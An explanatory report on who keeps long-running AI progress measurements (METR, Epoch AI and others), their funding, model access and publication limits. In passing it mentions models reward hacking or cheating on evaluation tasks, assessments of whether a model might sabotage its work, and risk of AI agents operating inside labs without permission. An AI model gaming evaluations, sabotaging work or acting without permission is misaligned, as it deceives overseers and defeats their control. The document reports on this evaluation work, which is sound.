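# Who keeps the long-running measurements of AI progress, and what could interrupt them: funding, model access and institutional continuity

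## The organisations that track AI over time, and what their series depend on

Governments, investors and newspapers follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) partly through measurements that a few organisations repeat year after year. These include the difficulty of the tasks that the best systems can complete, the computing power used to train them, and how widely firms use AI. The best known of these organisations include Epoch AI and METR, both nonprofits; the AI Index at Stanford University; the AI observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and a testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each depends on funding it does not control, and several need AI companies' permission for part of their work.

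A *tracker* is an organisation that publishes repeated, comparable measurements of AI over years. A *series* is one quantity that a tracker measures repeatedly by a stated method, so that readers can compare its values over time. A *gap* is a period in which a series has no new comparable value, or has one that nobody publishes.

Measuring the pace of AI progress requires at least two scores from the same test, but AI tests soon stop being useful. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the scores. A harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, followed in early 2025, and the best model at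 its release scored 13.4%. Models had not become worse, but nobody can say how much better they had become, because the two tests share no scale. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a May 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, describes the result as separate lines that nobody can connect into a long-term trend.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures AI progress on a scale of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t)), where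 p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, which is e^(a/b). This puts GPT-2, at about two seconds, on the same scale as GPT-5, at about three hours, a 5,400-fold difference by Lee's calculation. The scale remains useful only as long as someone keeps applying the same method to new models.

### Six trackers

Trackers differ in what they need from the companies that build AI. Some need *pre-release access*, which is a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it. Others can wait for the release but need *disclosure*, meaning facts a developer publishes about a model that outsiders cannot measure themselves, such as training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Trackers that compile laws, investments or press reports need neither, but they depend on someone continuing to collect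 those data.

Their sources of income differ just as much. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists both donations and paid work for AI developers, investors and government bodies. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free tokens from them (the units in which developers meter model use). The *AI Index*, a programme of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), relies on philanthropy. The US center long known as CAISI now has a new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements with developers are voluntary.

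| Tracker | Founded | Legal form | Main series | How often | Who pays | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Independent nonprofit | Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score per model, combined from many benchmarks); training compute | As models appear | Donors, above all the grantmaker Coefficient Giving; paid work | Public models; disclosure for compute |
| METR | 2023 | Nonprofit | Time horizon | Irregularly | Donors, UK AISI among them; a small EU contract; free tokens from developers | Public models; pre-release access for some results |
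| AI Index, Stanford HAI | 2017 (first report) | University programme | Technical, economic and policy indicators | Yearly, with no edition dated 2020 | Philanthropic gifts | Public data, other bodies' data and disclosure |
| OECD AI observatory | 2020 | Part of an intergovernmental organisation | National policies, investment, reported incidents | Continuously | Member governments and voluntary contributions | Public data and other bodies' data |
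| UK AISI | 2023 | Part of a government department | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards | Irregularly | UK public money | Pre-release access for many results |
| CAISI, NIST | 2023 (announced) | Office in a US federal agency | Assessments of individual models, American and foreign | Irregularly | US public money | Pre-release access for unreleased models; none for open-weight models, which anyone can download |

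Some rows in the table depend on others. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so any gap in METR's data would also appear in Epoch AI's series. METR runs its tests on Inspect, open-source software that UK AISI developed.

### Four supports, and how each one fails

A series needs money, access to models or to facts about them, staff who know the method, and freedom to publish.

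Trackers need money for salaries, computing and new tasks. When models begin to solve the hardest tasks in a suite, the suite can no longer put an upper bound on their ability, and somebody has to write harder ones and time humans on them. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single human baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for weeks to provide it. A tracker short of money may therefore keep publishing for some time while its measurements become less precise. The series is likely to break off more suddenly if the tracker depends on one large grant or on an appropriation, which is money a legislature grants a public body, usually for one year.

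A tracker needs access to a model to test it, and developers can suspend pre-release access at short notice, as some did in 2026. Trackers also need access to old models. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer public, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It had run o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the two models. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody else can test it with a new method, so fewer models link the old values to the new ones. Similarly, if a developer stops disclosing training compute, a tracker must leave the value blank or estimate it.

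The staff matter because the method is only partly written down. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine. Evaluators choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and try it on a small set of practice tasks. They then launch six runs on each task of the main set, about 1,000 runs in all, and restart any that break. Software and people search the results for reward hacks, where a model passed without doing the work, and several reviewers settle the doubtful cases. The process takes at least one to two weeks for each model. Small choices change the result. On the same tasks, METR measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 with its old software and 78 minutes with Inspect. METR publishes its analysis code, so a successor could repeat the calculation, but repeating the judgements would be harder. The Indian Express' *How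 do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as having only 30 people. A few departures could delay new values, or leave the remaining staff producing values that differ from earlier ones for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

Finally, these series depend on the freedom to publish. Some developers obtain a *review right*, a contractual right to see, edit or approve an evaluator's text before publication. Governments can also ask evaluators not to publish. Epoch AI prefers work with public outputs but makes exceptions for some sensitive government consulting. Withheld results leave a gap in the series even when the measurement itself succeeded.

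### No value, no comparable value, no published value

These failures can look the same on a chart, because each leaves the reader without a usable data point, but they require different remedies.

Sometimes a measurement is missing because nobody has finished it. After its May 8, 2026 update, METR's tracker page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR warned readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record, because its capacity is limited. An organisation can fill such a gap later if it has the time and staff and the model is still available.

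New values may also not be comparable with old ones. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 raised its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. From GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose 2.1-fold on the old tasks and 1.5-fold on the new ones, but a reader who compares the old value for GPT-5 with the new value for Claude Opus 4.5 gets a 2.3-fold rise. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the values of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. METR kept both versions of the January data public, so others can check how the old and new values relate.

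Adding harder tasks raises the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added tasks that are more open-ended and far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Without longer tasks, the series could not measure stronger models. But a time horizon measured on a different mix of tasks is a slightly different quantity, so some models must be tested on both the old and new mixes before the new values can be joined to the earlier ones.

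In the remaining case, the tracker has a result that the public does not see. From August to October 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder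 to check. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the text and whether findings depended on the missing parts. Without that right, outsiders could not tell whether a measurement had been withheld or never made.

### What six months without a value cost

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time for the time horizon of 196 days, about seven months, since 2019, and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, of June 2026, gives roughly four months for the recent trend. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months, so in a six-month gap in measurement the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 at the seven-month rate, 2.8 at the four-month rate and 4 at the 89-day rate. The factor of 4 is probably somewhat too high, since METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before the March repair lowered recent values.

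Suppose the last published horizon is 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 after the March fix. Six months later, the best model's horizon could be about 22, 34 or 50 hours, depending on the growth rate. That range runs from under three eight-hour days to more than six. Without the missing measurements, outsiders could not know which rate applied. After a year without measurements, the horizon could have grown anywhere from about 3.3-fold to 17-fold.

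A new measurement at the end of the gap recovers only part of what was lost. It establishes the endpoint, but not whether the rise was steady or came in one jump with a single model, which matters a good deal to anyone projecting it forward. The measurements are also imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, so growth of 1.8 times would fall within the uncertainty of a single measurement. Comparisons between two models are probably more reliable than that interval suggests, since both face the same tasks and share some of the error. Missing half a year of measurements is therefore tolerable at the slow rate of growth but a serious loss at the fast rate.

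### Public models and the frontier

Outsiders can test most models once they are on sale, so a series without pre-release access may run only a few weeks behind on those models. But developers release some models late, to few users or never. METR's tracker page covers public models, and METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. A series like this can include every model its rules cover and still lag the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist.

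The assessment at Anthropic gave outsiders an unusual view of the difference between released and unreleased models. METR's researchers saw results for three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026, and for a 2022 model that Anthropic had never released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the three recent models were better than any the public had seen (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the report on capabilities, tests and risks that it publishes with a model, had put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 and attributed the higher figure to the unreleased models.

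That difference is small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the shape of the curve may matter more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that public models alone allowed a calmer interpretation, in which Anthropic's Mythos model brought a one-time jump and progress then continued at its old pace, but that the internal models rule it out. Three additional points from one company are weak evidence for so firm a conclusion, but readers of a public series did not have them.

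The arithmetic above gives a rough estimate of the lag. A model that finished training in July and was still internal at the end of October had been out of public view for about three months. At a doubling time of four months, the frontier advances by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. This conversion is only illustrative, because METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index there, not the time horizon.

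Pre-release access shortens the lag for models that a developer is about to launch, since evaluators can finish their week or two of work before the release. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, evaluators need ongoing access inside the company, on terms that let them publish the result.

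## Epoch AI: one main donor, paid work for developers, and shrinking disclosure

Epoch AI works mostly from outside the companies it measures. It tests models that anyone can buy, collects scores published by others, and uses public evidence to estimate how much computing power went into a model. Losing pre-release access would therefore harm Epoch's series less than METR's. Epoch is more vulnerable to developers no longer publishing facts about their models, and nearly all its donations come from one donor.

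Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. They published a successful paper on trends in training compute in 2022 and then founded Epoch to continue the work. Until early 2025 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a younger project's money and legal duties. It then became an independent nonprofit with a four-person board that includes its director, Jaime Sevilla. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) put its full-time staff at 21 and its spending at $5 million, 70% more than the year before.

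Epoch's oldest series is a database of more than 3,500 models, with estimates of their training compute, size and training data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) dates from October 2025 and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. FrontierMath is a set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch also tracks the computing power, electricity use and construction of the largest data centres, using satellite images and permits.

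### The donors

Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Nine of the entries come from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

| Date on Epoch's list | Amount | Purpose, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
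| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data-centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

The main donor's total is 95.6% of the $50,056,707 in listed donations with a stated amount. Seven other donors gave the remaining $2.2 million, which would pay for about five months of work at the 2025 rate of spending. Each gave less than $700,000.

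The 96% is a share of donations. Epoch's full income also includes smaller gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant that Epoch lists without an amount, and client fees, which Epoch does not publish. Epoch reported raising $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators" in 2025, and the listed donations from that year total just under $10 million. If both figures follow the same accounting, everything else brought in only a few hundred thousand dollars. The accounting may differ, because grant dates are uncertain. Epoch dates the $4.1 million grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures, the foundation to which Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, dates it to February 2025 in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025).

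That grant was for two years. Epoch gives no term for the October 2026 grant, which is nearly as large as the previous eight combined. If Epoch spent $5 million a year, the grant would last about four and a half years. If spending instead kept growing by 70% a year from its 2025 level, it would cover 2027 and roughly the first third of 2028.

Coefficient has reason to keep funding Epoch because it uses Epoch's work. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages its grants in AI governance and policy, told Epoch that its reports were a frequent source of estimates for the forecasts that guide those grants. About 93% of Coefficient's money came as general support, which lets Epoch decide what to measure but means that a change of mind at one grantmaker would affect almost every series at once. Only the data-centre tracker has had a large grant of its own.

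### Clients and investments

Epoch's clients include several of the companies whose models it ranks. Google DeepMind commissioned a report on AI in 2030 and a paper on comparing models that were given different tests. Epoch developed the ECI from that paper's method. DeepMind and xAI also paid for evaluations of their models' mathematical ability, and OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath. Anthropic is listed only once, for a small pilot in 2024. Epoch has also worked for METR, the UK government, the EU AI Office and investors such as Sequoia Capital, and it sells a subscription and promises subscribers answers within 24 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*.

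Before it accepts a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. This is one of six questions it uses to choose partners; others cover price and whether it can learn from them. Epoch does not say that every contract must guarantee editorial independence. It commits more firmly to disclosing all research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

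Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that these would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page put this information under the heading "Conflict of Interest". Neither that version nor the current one gives the size of the holdings. The stocks would protect Epoch if AI boomed and Epoch's costs rose, but they would lose value in a slump. They also give Epoch a financial interest in an industry whose chip sales and data centres it reports on.

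### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder reported. That day Epoch released a new version of its FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions did not mention the company.

In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that Epoch had not told the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's funding. Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and keep the problems out of email to prevent leaks. The contractor believed that most of them expected only Epoch to hold the problems and run the test.

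Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who funded the benchmark and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was involved, but not which one. He added that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

Several commenters wanted that promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted this would help much, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. Others thought a ban on training missed the main risk, which was that a company holding the problems could test many small experimental models on them and keep whichever design choices raised the score. If Epoch ran the test instead, the company would get one score for each finished model. Some commenters were less worried. One pointed out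 that OpenAI already had a vast supply of hard problems, and another thought informing the public was worth some acceleration of AI. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful".

There was also confusion about whether anyone could check o3's score. Besiroglu referred to a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's number but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

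Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, but for 50 of them it would receive only the questions, not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the whole set and publish the results without asking permission. It had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which explains why the public did not know about OpenAI's involvement. But the agreement had not stopped Epoch from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, so it does not explain why many of the mathematicians did not know this.

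The held-out problems offer real but limited protection. A model with a true success rate of 25% would usually score between about 13% and 37% on 50 problems because of chance, so a test of that size could expose a badly inflated result but not a slightly inflated one. OpenAI later commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, in which Epoch holds back 20 of the 50 problems, which is a larger share but a smaller sample.

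A 2026 audit led Epoch to correct errors in 42% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Epoch then rescored some notable older models. Without those new scores, an apparent improvement could have come from the corrections alone. OpenAI appears on Epoch's client list for this audit too.

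Because of OpenAI's ownership, Epoch may not give FrontierMath's questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. If Epoch closed, a successor could continue the series on the same problems only with the consent of OpenAI, whose models it would be testing. The database of models is much safer, because anyone may download, copy and extend it as long as they credit Epoch.

### Training compute when developers say nothing

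Anyone could take over the database, but keeping it useful depends on what developers publish. Epoch counts training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. If a developer publishes the number, Epoch copies it. Otherwise Epoch has to estimate it, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how.

The preferred method requires knowing the size of the model and of its training data. For most language models, compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the amount of text processed in training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each piece of text: about two when the model processes the text and about four more in the step that then adjusts the parameters.

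If those details are missing, Epoch can work from the hardware. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the large version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At best, a V100 performs 125 trillion operations per second in the number format that Epoch assumes OpenAI used. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch assumes that they reached 30% of that speed:

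2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch puts the usual range for large runs at 30% to 50%. At 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, so this assumption changes it by less than a factor of two. The estimate is fairly good because OpenAI supplied the chip type and the chip-days.

For GPT-4, Epoch relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. It labels such values "Speculative", meaning it is 90% confident that the true figure is within a factor of about 31 in either direction. The top of that range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Values labeled "Confident" have a margin of a factor of three.

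When even rumours about a model's compute are scarce, Epoch can infer it from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score across models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. It combines the results across benchmarks with whatever it knows about the developer's resources. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects performance, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two. As more values in the database come from benchmark scores, fewer remain that can be used to test whether extra compute still improves models.

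Estimating compute from benchmark scores also goes wrong when training methods improve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, although it was better at many tasks. Epoch credited new techniques for the later stage of training, which could cut the compute needed in the earlier, much larger stage about tenfold for the same performance. A curve fitted to older models would have wrongly implied that GPT-5 used more compute because it scored higher. Epoch tries to avoid this error by comparing only models of similar efficiency, but it needs recent models with known compute to do so, and it has much less compute data for closed models than for open ones, especially among recent releases. Even for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, it was confident only about which used more compute and called the exact numbers uncertain.

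These weaknesses are easy to miss on a chart. The database explorer plots only models with an estimate, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public, so a model whose developer discloses nothing may not appear. *Frontier training compute*, by Poleg, uses Epoch's data to plot the largest estimate so far at each date through August 2026. Poleg cautions that values for recent and undisclosed models may change. Missing data is especially hard to notice on this kind of line, because the line stays flat if the largest new model has no estimate. If Epoch's estimate for one model is much too high, the line remains too high until a larger model overtakes it or Epoch revises the number.

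The slope also depends on which models are counted. Epoch estimated in 2025 that compute for the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which would give a 56-fold rise over two and a half years. Yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute. The largest models were often not the best. For example, xAI had trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The threefold figure is uncertain because it compares several models with GPT-4, whose compute figure is speculative.

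Even with full disclosure, it would be unclear whether a large model's compute should count towards a smaller model's total when a developer uses the large model to write training data for the smaller one. The final training run also uses only a small part of the computing that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final runs of the models it released.

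Epoch has been moving towards quantities it can estimate without knowing how a company trained a particular model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched a series on the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. On November 18, 2026, none of the ten latest items in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covered an individual model's training compute. Several were about chips, and one put growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These series can show how much capacity the industry has but not how much of it went into a given model, which someone must know to apply a law with a compute threshold.

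### Scoring models that few people can use

The ECI needs no facts about how a developer trained a model, only test scores, and Epoch does not have to produce all of them itself. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the method's standard form, a model's expected score s on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. Results from many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks fix all three values. Once D and α are known, any new score gives an estimate of C, which is D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α. Epoch can therefore place a model that it has never run, as long as someone else publishes enough scores. A developer that chooses which scores to publish can also flatter its model, however, and a score close to 100% says little about ability beyond the fact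 that the test was too easy.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected users, was one such case. To check Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and combined them with a modified version of the ECI. It concluded that the model was a major advance at building exploits, code that takes advantage of software weaknesses. Most of the benchmarks measured that skill, so the result is weaker evidence about the model's ability to find weaknesses. An unsigned page of notes titled *Epoch AI* names Epoch and METR as having tested the model before release. Epoch's client list has no entry for Anthropic in 2026, so any such test was probably unpaid or too small to list.

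Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, is harder to interpret for restricted models. Epoch publishes a table of the models that set a new ECI record. Its entries for reasoning models go from GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June, with no row for Mythos Preview. Either Epoch had no general score for Mythos Preview or the score did not beat the record, but the table doesn't show which.

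The scores are also less exact than a ranking suggests. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The record had risen by about 17 points a year since November 2025, so the width of that interval equals more than four months of progress. In September, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, just two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

Since Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system cards have included the company's own version of the index, the "Anthropic ECI", which uses Epoch's method but adds internal benchmarks. Anthropic publishes the results only as a plot, so a statistician who has worked for both METR and Epoch had to read the values off the image for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. According to the same unsigned notes, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because too few benchmarks link the internal data to the public data. Outsiders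 therefore cannot add Anthropic's scores for unreleased models to Epoch's series.

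## METR: donations, free model access, and six months without a robust new time horizon

Epoch AI cannot add Anthropic's internal scores to its index, but METR has worked directly with such data. METR has tested unreleased models since 2023, and in 2026 it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records. Between May 8 and November 20, 2026, it published no new time horizon that it considered robust, even though developers were still giving it access and it had reported no loss of funding.

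METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, and became a separate organisation in 2023.

### Donations, free tokens and a stricter rule on gifts

METR's first large award came through the Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organisation TED that pools money from donors such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) reports an award of about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR.

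The announcement gives no end date for the money. Epoch spent about $240,000 per employee in 2025, and at that rate a staff of 30 would use up $17 million in just under two and a half years, or by early 2027. METR may well spend faster, because it recruits people AI companies also want to hire. It has told potential donors that fundraising limits its hiring.

METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and UK AISI among its supporters. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main donor, is not on the list, so METR would probably be less affected than Epoch if that funder changed its mind. But the list gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much METR depends on its largest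 donor.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses free tokens from them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Several companies have provided free access even when METR was not evaluating a particular model. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR could still buy access to that company's public models, but each time-horizon measurement takes about 1,000 runs, and METR would have to pay for them with money it now spends on salaries and new tasks.

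METR has tightened its rule on gifts from AI company employees. In an earlier appeal to donors, it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. The ban on directed gifts should also cover those that employees recommend through an intermediary, such as a charitable fund that takes their advice on grants. METR does not mention former employees in the rule.

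METR's donation page gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. The old limit allowed people with a financial stake in AI companies to supply almost half of METR's budget, and this conflict of interest was growing as Anthropic's listing made its employees richer. The new rule removes most of the conflict but also prevents METR from accepting a large new source of donations. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

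### What developers provided, and what they could remove

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three, which cover open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

The first report covered GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR later clarified that its work should not be considered an audit of either model. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect the companies' release decisions. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

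By June 2026, developers were providing much more. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in METR (2026), OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with reduced safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers). OpenAI also answered questions about risk and supplied a guide to its agent software.

Such access improves a measurement but can make it harder to compare with others. METR's tasks include cybersecurity work, which a released model may refuse to do. A version with fewer safeguards could therefore have a longer measured time horizon without being more capable. Evaluators can check for this if they have both versions, as METR did with Sol. A raw chain of thought can also reveal cheating that isn't visible in the final answer, so a model may appear to cheat more often only because its developer shared more.

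METR worked under an NDA again, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR considers it reasonable for companies to check for confidential details, since otherwise they could not share such details with evaluators. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover confidentiality and not its conclusions about risk. METR reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. It could also freely publish anything based only on information that is now public, which should include a released model's time horizon.

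METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still supports such arrangements as a way to develop evaluation methods before formal oversight begins. The informal understanding seems to have worked in this case, but it would offer little protection if a company badly wanted to suppress a result.

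The terms were different for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR had an unpaid agreement with Anthropic and 10 business days of access through the company's programming interface (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Ten business days is about the minimum METR needs for a time-horizon measurement and leaves little time to repeat failed runs. METR instead used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The result was a judgement about AI research at Anthropic and did not add a data point to the time-horizon series.

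According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found that Opus 5.5 made moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1, not a sudden jump, and thought it was unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this.

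METR has also reviewed companies' own arguments about risk. Early in 2026, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR promised to update its review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, was a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. METR used a questionnaire for it, and OpenAI updated some of its answers for the Sol evaluation. If companies keep answering the same questions, their replies could eventually form a series, but it would rely on their honesty.

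METR's deepest access so far was at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Anthropic had the right to redact, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms protected METR's conclusions better than its agreement with OpenAI had.

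They gave readers less help in checking those conclusions. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, with great uncertainty, but the company redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, as Rodriguez notes. The number matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, not by extra staff or computing power. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, thezvi reports. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

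ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details, and argued that faster competitors would worsen the risks that concerned METR. Readers cannot easily test this argument, because they cannot judge how useful the redacted details would be to a competitor without seeing them.

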